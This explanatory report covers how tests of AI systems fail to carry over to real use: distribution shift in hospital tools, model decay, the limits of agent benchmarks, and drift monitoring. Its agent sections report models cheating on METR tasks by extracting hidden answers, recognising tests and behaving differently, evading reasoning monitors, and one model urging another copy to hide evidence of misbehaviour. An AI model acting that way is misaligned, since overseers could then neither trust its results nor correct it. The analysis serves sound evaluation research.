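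Measuring the distance is hard even after the change. A hospital could train a classifier to tell last year's films from this year's. If the classifier is right 80% of the time on equal numbers of each, the distance is at least 0.6. This gives only a minimum, but calculating the bound requires a maximum. The classifier also uses only the films, so it would miss a change in the correct answers. If this year's films had a new date stamp in the corner, the classifier could tell the two years apart every time. The distance would then be 1 and the bound would allow any level of risk, although the stamp might do no harm.

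### Separating changed inputs from changed answers

An analyst who has the correct answers for some cases from the new conditions can at least work out why performance changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts whether people have a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where the training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. Accuracy might be lower in Maryland because more people there are of the kinds the model often gets wrong, or because people with the same recorded characteristics are more or less likely to have a job there than in West Virginia.

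The method compares the two places on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. Suppose the X-ray hospital merges with the rehabilitation centre, so that films of seated patients rise from 20% to 80% of the total. At the same time, the hospital adopts a stricter definition of "normal", which changes some correct answers. The shared distribution is then half films of standing patients and half films of seated patients.

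| Conditions | Standing / seated films | Error rate, standing / seated | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix, old definition | 80% / 20% | 2% / 10% | 3.6% |
| Shared mix, old definition | 50% / 50% | 2% / 10% | 6.0% |
| Shared mix, new definition | 50% / 50% | 3% / 15% | 9.0% |
| New mix, new definition | 20% / 80% | 3% / 15% | 12.6% |

The error rate rises by nine percentage points. The first and last steps change only the mix of films and together account for six points. The middle step changes only the definition and accounts for the other three. The hospital could address the six-point increase by retraining the tool with more seated films. To address the three-point increase, it needs films labelled under the new definition, because more films with the old labels would train the tool to give wrong answers.

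The result depends partly on the order of the steps. The definition would account for 1.8 points if the analyst changed it before the mix, and 4.2 if it changed afterward. The shared distribution is a reasonable compromise, and Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions did not depend much on how they defined it. The method also can't compare old and new answers for films unlike any in the old data, such as those from the mobile machine, so it counts errors on them as an effect of changed inputs.

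The cause of a decline in performance may differ between groups of patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for finding subgroups for which a model's performance has fallen unusually far, and recommends that experts in the field set the minimum size for both the subgroup and the fall. Like the decomposition, the method explains a decline that has already happened.

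### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Even a supplier who knew the future conditions might not be able to predict from the old test score how a particular model would behave in them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models with equally good scores on held-out data. The developer can't use the score to choose between these models, so an arbitrary detail of training determines which one the developer gets.

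Epidemic models give a simple example. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and *D* is the average number of days for which they remain infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate of about β − 1/*D* per day, so early data can identify this difference but not β and *D* separately. A model with β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and a model with β = 0.7 and *D* = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day. They fit the early cases equally well, so testing them on a random held-out portion of the early data cannot distinguish them. But the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 4.5%.

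Models that perform similarly well on one group of people can differ much more on another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants occur together in clusters, so each model used different variants to represent the same clusters. The models had similar errors on British people in a UK health database, but their errors varied far more on people the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the best model for the first group did little to identify a good model for the second.

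In one study, researchers trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. All scored close to 75.9% on the standard test, but their scores differed on tests under changed conditions. The researchers found the same pattern in the other applications they studied, including medical images and health records.

In Yao and colleagues' results for predicting deaths in hospital, performance varied more between training runs when the models were tested on later patients. Across three random seeds, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.006 on patients from the training period and 0.09 on later patients. That is a fifteenfold increase, though three runs are too few for a precise estimate.

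Underspecification concerns models with the same held-out score, unlike the failure of "accuracy on the line", which concerns models with different scores. It matters most when a supplier retrains a product. Even if version 3 has the same held-out score as version 2, the hospital's trial of version 2 on mobile films may not apply to it. The two versions could have learned to recognise disease by different features, and blur from the mobile machine might obscure only those that version 3 uses.

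### How quickly models age

Yao and colleagues trained models on data from earlier years, then tested them on held-out data from those years and on data from later years. The table gives their results for ordinary training, as percentages except for the AUC.

| Task | Years covered | Score, training period | Score, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a US school yearbook photograph | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
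| Land use from a satellite image | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 2008–2019 | 0.909 | 0.729 |
| Topic of a news headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Subject of a research paper from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

None of the other methods the researchers tried was consistently more robust than ordinary training. The paper's summary gives an average drop of 20%, but the drops in the table average about 15% of the original score. More importantly, the researchers chose tasks on which performance fell substantially and left out the rainfall data, where it did not. The table therefore shows that large losses happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

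Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) reported in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* that 91% of models degrade with time. They applied four types of model to 32 datasets, 128 combinations in all. For each combination they simulated 20,000 deployments, training the model on a year of data up to a random date and testing it days, months or years later. They then divided the later error by the error at the time of training. Some models stayed accurate for years, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly.

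The 91% figure should be read with caution because the paper gives no threshold for how much decline counts as degradation. Also, 26 of the 32 datasets concern flight delays at US airports or the prices of individual shares, so the combinations of model and dataset are far from independent. Vela and colleagues argue that changes in the data cannot fully explain ageing, because one model stayed stable while another trained on the same data failed. That comparison is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it doesn't rule out a change in the data that affected only one of the models.

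Madaan and colleagues report that, by a standard measure of text prediction, a model trained once on news from January 2012 did about 30% worse on later months than one updated with recent data. They also tried to anticipate future changes by averaging past versions of a model or projecting the trend in its internal settings, but no method consistently beat using the latest version.

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared types of model on three datasets. On yearbook portraits, accuracy was 7 to 14 percentage points lower on later years than on the training period. When sorting research papers into seven subjects, most models lost only about three points of AUC. They conclude that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust after deployment. On the portraits, the most accurate networks fell furthest, from about 93% to 79%, but the steadiest one fell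 from 69% to 62% and so still made more errors on average. Its stability could matter only very long after the training period, when the models' accuracies converged and all approached chance.

Studies in hospitals report smaller losses in AUC, though some found other problems:

- A model that predicts missed MRI appointments had an AUC of 0.65 in validation and 0.61 over the next 13 months of live data, according to *From prediction to practice*.
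- *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a modest but statistically significant fall for a model of death after surgery. The original data included outpatients and the new data covered inpatients, so time may not be the only cause.
- In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong trained a model separately on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested every version on patients from 2018. The AUC was 0.852 for the version trained on 2008 data and 0.878 for 2017, with a peak of 0.881 for 2013. Data nine years older therefore cost less than 0.03.

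In two other hospital studies, the AUC held steady while the predictions got worse. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested a model on 152 later patients whose recorded characteristics did not differ significantly from those of the original group. The AUC was still 0.88, but the model now overestimated risk on average and its predictions were too extreme. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed an emergency-department model through six simulated years of use. Its average AUC rose slightly, from 0.860 in the training period to 0.875, but its average daily error in predicting beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Although the 0.04 figure probably understates the error because it comes from data used to build the model, the later error would still be a serious problem for a manager planning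 beds.

The insurance model's precision-based score fell partly because a smaller share of claims was denied. The score dropped from 0.881 in the first month to 0.777 over the whole year, while the share of claims denied dropped from 45% to 33%. The model's ordinary AUC, which does not directly depend on that share, fell by only 0.035.

These results don't establish a general rate at which performance declines, so a hospital needs evidence about its own tool's task. One model lost more AUC over 13 months of MRI appointments than intensive-care models lost with data nine years out of date.

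### Zillow's home-buying programme

A poor forecast can be costly when a business acts on it thousands of times, as the property company Zillow did. Its Zillow Offers programme, which began in 2018, bought homes to renovate and resell. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

Zillow Group wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million that quarter because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to take over. In November it announced it would close the programme and cut a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

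The write-down comes to roughly $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reported that Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the average shortfall was about 8%. An error of that size would be unremarkable on a single house. Zillow's errors did so much damage because most were in the same direction, and buying more homes does not average out a shared error.

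Zillow's overestimates of resale prices are well documented, and the company cited the difficulty of forecasting as a reason for closing. The claim that its algorithm failed goes beyond this evidence. Fortune (2021) attributed the closure to the company's technology failing to forecast prices accurately, but Barton's quoted words are about the unpredictability of prices and do not single out any software. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* also reports that the programme needed too much capital. Two weeks before the closure, Zillow had attributed a pause in buying to a backlog of renovations and limited capacity. Such delays would also require Zillow to forecast further ahead, and ZDNet reports that it found prices too hard to predict six months or more in advance.

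The market was changing too. Fortune reports that sales of homes priced below $250,000 were flat year over year in May 2021 but down 23% in September. This fits the theory that forecasts based on a rising market failed when the market slowed, but does not prove it. To test it, outsiders would need the forecast and actual sale price for each home, and a record of when staff overrode the software or decided to bid more.

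### What better tests can add

A split by time is more informative when the gap between training and test data matches the intended use. If a hospital plans to run the X-ray tool for two years between reviews, the supplier should test versions of it on films made up to two years after their training data ended. It should repeat this from several starting dates, since the advertising study found a performance gap at one date and almost none at another. The tested versions cannot be trained on the most recent data. The supplier can retrain on all the data before release, but because of underspecification, the released version may not behave like the ones it tested.

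The number of periods limits this evidence more than the number of films. Ten years of data contain only five separate two-year periods. If the tool's performance did not seriously decline in any of the five, and the periods were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a serious decline in the next one would still be 45%. Adding more films to each period would not lower that bound. Similarly, *Development and Temporal Validation of Staged Prediction Models* says that its own test on later patients does not establish long-term stability or performance at other hospitals.

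Stress tests check particular conditions directly. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types: scoring subgroups separately, testing on data with a different distribution, and altering one feature of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. The supplier of the X-ray tool could blur existing films to imitate a mobile machine, then reject any version whose answers changed too often. This test can distinguish between models with equal scores, and the supplier can run it before the mobile machine arrives. However, the blur will copy only the differences that the supplier knows about from machines already in use.

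A prospective trial follows the system on new cases as they arrive. If clinicians see the output, the trial can also show how they respond, which old data cannot show however it is split. The surgical study recorded cases in which clinicians intervened because of the model. But patients in such a trial bear the risk of the system's mistakes. Silent running avoids that risk because the system makes predictions alongside existing practice and staff don't see them. It exposes problems that arise with current patients and live data feeds, but not the effects of staff relying on the tool.

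Frequent retraining can also help. In the emergency-department simulation, retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better. But each retraining creates a new model that needs its own stress tests, even if its score on ordinary tests is unchanged.

All these methods rely on conditions that have already occurred, or on a tester's guess about new ones. The MRI researchers ran their model silently for 13 months, longer than many hospitals would wait. Prostate scans made up 2% to 3% of appointments in the training data. Their share rose to 5% during the silent test and to nearly 10% by the end of the period in which the hospital acted on the model's predictions.

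## Why test results for language models and agents may not carry over to real use

An X-ray tool gives one answer for each film, so a hospital can test the tool in much the same way as it would use it. This kind of testing is harder for an agent, which is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. An agent that books follow-up scans might read a radiologist's report, look for a free appointment and write to the patient. Its test score depends on the model and on its tools, instructions, budget and test environment, any of which may differ in the hospital. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

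### What a benchmark score measures besides the model

A harness is the software that connects a model to its task. It passes instructions to the model, runs the tools and determines how much the model can still see of its own earlier work.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's September 2026 flagship model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses long histories, a step OpenAI calls compaction. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

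| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter. Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. At high effort, the adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $40,705 for the standard run.

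OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains a similar gap for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in settings that raise its models' scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found a larger gap when it tested Astra.

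ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Comparing scores across harnesses can be misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

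An assurance claim about an agent must specify the harness, tools, instructions, effort setting and budget as well as the model. If a hospital's privacy rules forbid storing the model's reasoning between steps, a test that preserved the reasoning would be poor evidence about the hospital's agent, even though both use the same model version.

### What a 50% time horizon hides

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its software tasks and records their times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this predicted chance is 50%. A five-hour horizon describes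 the difficulty of the tasks and does not mean that the agent can work unsupervised for five hours.

On METR's original set of tasks, the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. The curve has the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons for Opus 4.5 give a *k* of about 0.58. On the same curve, success would reach 90% only for tasks that take a person about seven minutes, and 99% only for tasks of about seven seconds. The last figure is an extrapolation that nobody should take literally. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. A hospital that needs 99% reliability therefore learns little from a 50%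 horizon.

The same 50% success rate can also result from different patterns of failure. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on the mixed third was 50%, retrying every failed task once would raise the share completed from 50% to only 58%. If each attempt at every task had instead had an independent 50% chance of success, retrying would have raised the share to 75%. Either gain depends on someone noticing that the first attempt failed.

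METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and software can check the answers. METR calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work and reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. Agents' success rates also drop substantially when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic check. The human completion times used to measure task length come from people new to the project, who would usually be slower than the regular staff. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore save an experienced employee much less than two hours.

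### Too few long tasks, and a model that cheated

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's current set take a person 16 hours or more. If an agent completed all five, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such tasks would still be 45%. METR labels any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Estimates below that limit can also be imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has to guess human completion times more often for long tasks.

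METR's results held up reasonably well when it changed its tasks and test software in January 2026. The new horizon estimates for 14 models generally lay within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The speed of progress is therefore better established than the horizon of any one model, which is what a hospital needs to know when choosing an agent.

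METR (2026) calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in three ways, and the estimate depended mostly on how it treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

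| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if a cheated result would be useless in practice. If the booking agent marked a scan as "confirmed" without booking it, the patient would be worse off than if the agent had reported an error. However, counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in a test may not match the rate in a hospital.

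METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* in November 2026. The update includes longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. A long time horizon on automatically checked tasks is therefore weak evidence about work that only an expert can assess.

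Results also differ widely between benchmarks. Two months after Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12% on their own test of work in fields such as chip design, law and finance. They work for SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, and chose the fields where they expect AI to earn the most.

Buyers can also read too much into independent tests of a model. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and tested it on five tasks. The main question was whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR states in its summary that it does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties, that is, whether it acts as its developers intend. A hospital could not cite this evaluation as evidence that an agent based on the model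 would follow the hospital's booking rules.

### Testing an agent over many steps

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, describe five assumptions of simple software testing that agents strain:

- Repeating a test gives the same result. The booking agent may take a different route each time, even from the same starting point.
- Tests of the parts, with some tests of how they connect, support a claim about the whole. Many agent failures arise from the way the model, its memory, its tools and its users interact.
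- Exact rules define a correct output. "Refer doubtful cases to a person" leaves open which cases are doubtful.
- Testers can hold the surroundings constant. The agent deals with a calendar that other people are changing and with patients who reply unpredictably.
- Correctness established before release will last. The agent's memory, software updates and hospital routines can all change its behaviour later.

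Tests of single steps are not enough to show whether an agent can complete a whole task. If booking a patient's scan takes 20 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of success, the whole booking succeeds only 67% of the time. Real steps are not independent. An agent may notice and correct a mistake, which makes the true figure higher, or one mistake may spoil everything that follows. Suppose the agent reads "six weeks" in the original report as "six months". It then finds a free appointment in the wrong month, books it and writes a clear letter with the wrong date. Each later step would pass its own test, but the scan would be more than four months late. To catch this, a tester has to compare the final booking with the report.

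An agent's mistakes also affect which cases it meets, because each action helps determine the next input. An agent that books the wrong scan may receive a complaint from the patient, which a test made up of successful bookings would never contain. Hospital staff could create the same gap by testing each step with a correct result from the previous step.

Tests usually use simulated calendars and messages, which can differ from real ones in ways the tester does not expect. Tests can also have unintended contact with the outside world. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during evaluations that were supposed to be isolated.

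Researchers have given more attention to how agents behave in tests than to whether the results last. Of the 262 papers on validation that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 mainly concerned behaviour and 14 concerned validity over time. These counts measure the amount of published work on each subject, not its quality, and they depend on one reviewer's choice of papers.

### Evaluation awareness

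Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, matters because a test can estimate future risk only if it samples the system's ordinary behaviour. The X-ray tool gives the same answer whether a tester or a radiologist supplies the film, because its output depends only on the film. A language model, however, may recognise a test from clues such as invented names, an unusually tidy database or an improbable opportunity to break a rule. If it then behaves differently, the test measures only how it behaves when such clues are present. Adding more cases with the same clues would not help, and Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare responses would fail for the same reason.

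Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. The effect of such a rise depends on how the model behaves when it recognises a test. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *b* its rate of harmful behaviour when it doesn't, and *c* the rate when it does. The test then measures

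measured rate = (1 − *a*) × *b* + *a* × *c*.

Suppose the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so *c* is zero, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises 20.6% of test runs, the rate in real use will be about 1.26 times the measured rate, which is a modest error for a rare behaviour. If it recognises 90%, the rate in real use will be ten times the measured rate. If it recognises every test, testers cannot estimate *b*.

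The formula also holds only if the model is equally likely to recognise every test run. It may most easily recognise the tests that offer a tempting chance to misbehave, in which case recognising even 20% of runs could hide most of the misbehaviour. Testers may also underestimate *a*, because they usually look for awareness in the model's written reasoning, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it there.

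Evaluation awareness has continued to increase in newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the developer's report on the model's tests and risks. The card states that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Most of its alignment test results were similar to GPT-6 Astra's. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores suggest OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. He also thinks it safe to assume that future Astra models will always be aware that they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. The first argument is reasonable, since a higher *a* with the same measured rate could hide a higher *b*. The second needs more evidence than the card's comparison of two models.

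A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave worse in real use. It might act the same way in both settings, or it might behave worse in the test because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. A tester could investigate by removing the clues that reveal the test from some copies of a task and comparing the results. Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test would be less reliable, because the remaining runs may contain fewer difficult situations and may still include some in which the model recognised the test without saying so.

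METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol found obvious cheating and reasoning about the test environment. The cheating somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less in tests, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. A better score could then mean either that the model is safer or that the test no longer detects misbehavior.

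METR's usual tests measure what a model can do, but an assurance claim also needs to cover what it is likely to do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes early plans to study this likely behavior, including whether models may take catastrophic actions in practice. Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for that work, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would look safe however capable it was.

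### How agents perform on real work

Success rates measured in real use avoid many of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how well coding agents do the work that its own researchers give them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* groups the results by how long the tasks would take a person.

| Human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
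|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours in October than on tasks of two to four hours in March, so they also improved rapidly on real work. But they succeeded less often than METR's tests would suggest. Even the lowest of the three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, implies that it would complete well over half of METR's tasks of two to four hours. Four months later, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of their tasks of that length.

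Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run models for users. A company that mostly does the second kind of work could expect a success rate far below the 46% average. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable time to correct.

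OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, according to a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rise from 23% to 46% in the share of short research tasks that agents complete on their own would understate the improvement if staff began giving agents harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

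In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam estimates that agents doing real work reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

Part of this gap comes from different measures of human time. Naam notes that a specialist might finish a METR task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people who set its times, which could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. He also inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI ability, so the comparison does not test a forecast made before a particular model's release. To test one, a developer would have to publish an expected failure rate before release, then measure the same failure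 in real use with the same harness and definition. Naam's figures are good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do at work, but his estimate of how much is rough.

### Making tests more like real use

One remedy is to build tests from what people want an agent to do. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* describes how OpenAI surveyed about 4,000 people, then had about 100 users write tasks, supply the personal context and set the marking criteria. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, against 49.3% for GPT-5.2, which was released nine months earlier. The tasks are probably closer to everyday needs than puzzle games. However, OpenAI required the users to understand their subject well, so their requests may have been clearer than most people's. The test also measures what users said they wanted, which may differ from what they ask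 for once they have the product.

A hospital could instead use past requests from its own records. These would contain the spelling mistakes, missing details and contradictory instructions that test writers tend to leave out, and they would give a model fewer clues that it was being tested. But records from when clerks booked the scans do not show what patients would write to an agent. They also contain patients' replies to the clerks' questions, and if the agent asked different ones, the hospital would have to simulate the answers, which could again give the model clues that it was being tested.

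Repeated runs can distinguish tasks that an agent always completes from those it completes only sometimes. METR uses six runs, which are too few to establish high reliability, because an agent with an 80% chance of completing a task would succeed in all six about a quarter of the time. Repetition also does not correct for an unrealistic harness or a model that recognises the test every time.

In a staged release, a developer gives the system to a few users or limits its powers, then expands access or powers if the results are good. Developers often begin with their own staff. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring of internal use with revealing incidents, including some in which a model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A staged release exposes the system to real work, but early users bear the risk, and their approval can be misleading, as it was in OpenAI's trial of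 the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

A hospital could start by having the booking agent draft bookings that a clerk checks against the radiologist's report before sending. The clerk's corrections would supply the ground truth. If 500 drafts contained no serious errors, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious errors would be 0.6%, which still allows for about one a day at 200 bookings a day. If the trial covered only routine scans, the hospital would still have no estimate of the error rate for urgent cancer referrals.

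## What drift monitoring detects after deployment, and what it misses

Monitoring uses the cases a system meets after deployment, so it can provide evidence about conditions that testers did not anticipate. But these cases usually arrive without ground truth, so most drift monitors measure change in the data, which may or may not do harm. A hospital can measure immediately whether this month's X-rays are darker than last year's, but it needs a radiologist to find out whether its tool still reads them correctly.

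### The parts of a monitor

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 papers, blogs and other sources on the subject. In the basic design they describe, software records a model's inputs and predictions and calculates metrics that reveal a departure from expected behaviour. For the X-ray tool, the hospital could set this up in six steps:

1. It chooses reference data that represent the approved conditions, such as the 5,000 films from its original test.
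2. It defines a live window, such as all films from the past four weeks.
3. It picks a statistic that measures how far the window differs from the reference data.
4. It sets a threshold above which the difference counts as a change.
5. It arranges for the software to alert a named person when the statistic passes the threshold.
6. It decides how that person should look for the cause and respond.

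The first two choices limit what the monitor can detect. If the hospital compared each month with the month before, it could miss a slow change. For example, if one patient group's share grew by one percentage point a month, each comparison would show little change, but after two years the share would be 24 points higher than in the original test. A short window gives noisy results, while a long one delays the alarm because older films dilute a recent change.

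The hospital can calculate the statistic from the tool's inputs, from its outputs or, where ground truth exists, from its errors.

### Monitoring the inputs

The population stability index (PSI) is a simple statistic for inputs. An analyst divides cases into groups and compares each group's share in the reference data, *p*, with its share in the live window, *q*:

PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) · ln(*q*/*p*), summed over all groups.

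Suppose films of patients with a suspected collapsed lung, for whom a missed finding can be fatal, rise from 1% to 3% of the total. The index is

0.02 × ln(3) + (−0.02) × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.022.

If the hospital's alert level is 0.1, no alarm goes off, although three times as many patients are now exposed to a fatal error. The group would have to exceed 6% of all films to trigger one. If the hospital's two fixed machines each took half of the films and one now takes 66%, the index is 0.106 and the alarm goes off. Yet the tool may read films from both machines equally well. The formula multiplies each group's relative growth by the change in its share, so a rare group adds little to the index even when it grows quickly.

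A fixed alert level also does not adjust for the number of films in the window. With ten groups and only 90 films, the index averages about 0.1 by chance alone.

A two-sample test takes sample size into account. It calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if both sets of data came from the same distribution. For a single number such as a patient's age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of patients below each age in the two sets and uses the largest gap. With about 300 films, a test on the share showing a collapsed lung would have about an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 1% to 3%.

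With large samples, these tests instead flag very small changes. A hospital group with 100,000 films a month would get a highly significant result if one machine's share of them moved from 50% to 51%. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) report that two-sample tests raise too many alerts unless someone who knows the application sets the thresholds. They add that many shifts are harmless and that some failures involve no detectable shift.

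The hospital could monitor the collapsed-lung group separately, for example with an alarm when the group's share of films passes 2%. This ties the threshold to the harm instead of to the overall amount of change. It works only if someone thought of the group in advance and records which films belong to it.

### Detecting subgroup shifts in images

Other tests can compare whole images without a list of groups. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) compares three of them.

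A classifier-based test trains a neural network to tell older reference images from recent ones. If the network gives clearly different scores to reference and recent images it was not trained on, the two sets probably differ. To judge whether the difference is clear, the analyst shuffles the "reference" and "recent" labels many times and checks how often shuffling alone produces a difference as large. A kernel test compares the similarity of images within each set with their similarity across the two sets. An output-based test applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the medical model's own predictions.

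The main experiment used 130,576 photographs of the retina. A model that graded diabetic eye disease was 86.8% accurate overall, but its accuracy varied between subgroups. The researchers simulated a shift by drawing the "recent" images entirely from one subgroup. They repeated each test 100 times, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm, and counted how often the test detected the shift.

| Recent images come only from | Model's accuracy on them | Classifier test, 30 images | Classifier test, 100 images | Kernel test, 100 images | Kernel test, 500 images |
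|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-quality photographs | 84.5% | 73% | 100% | 22% | 94% |
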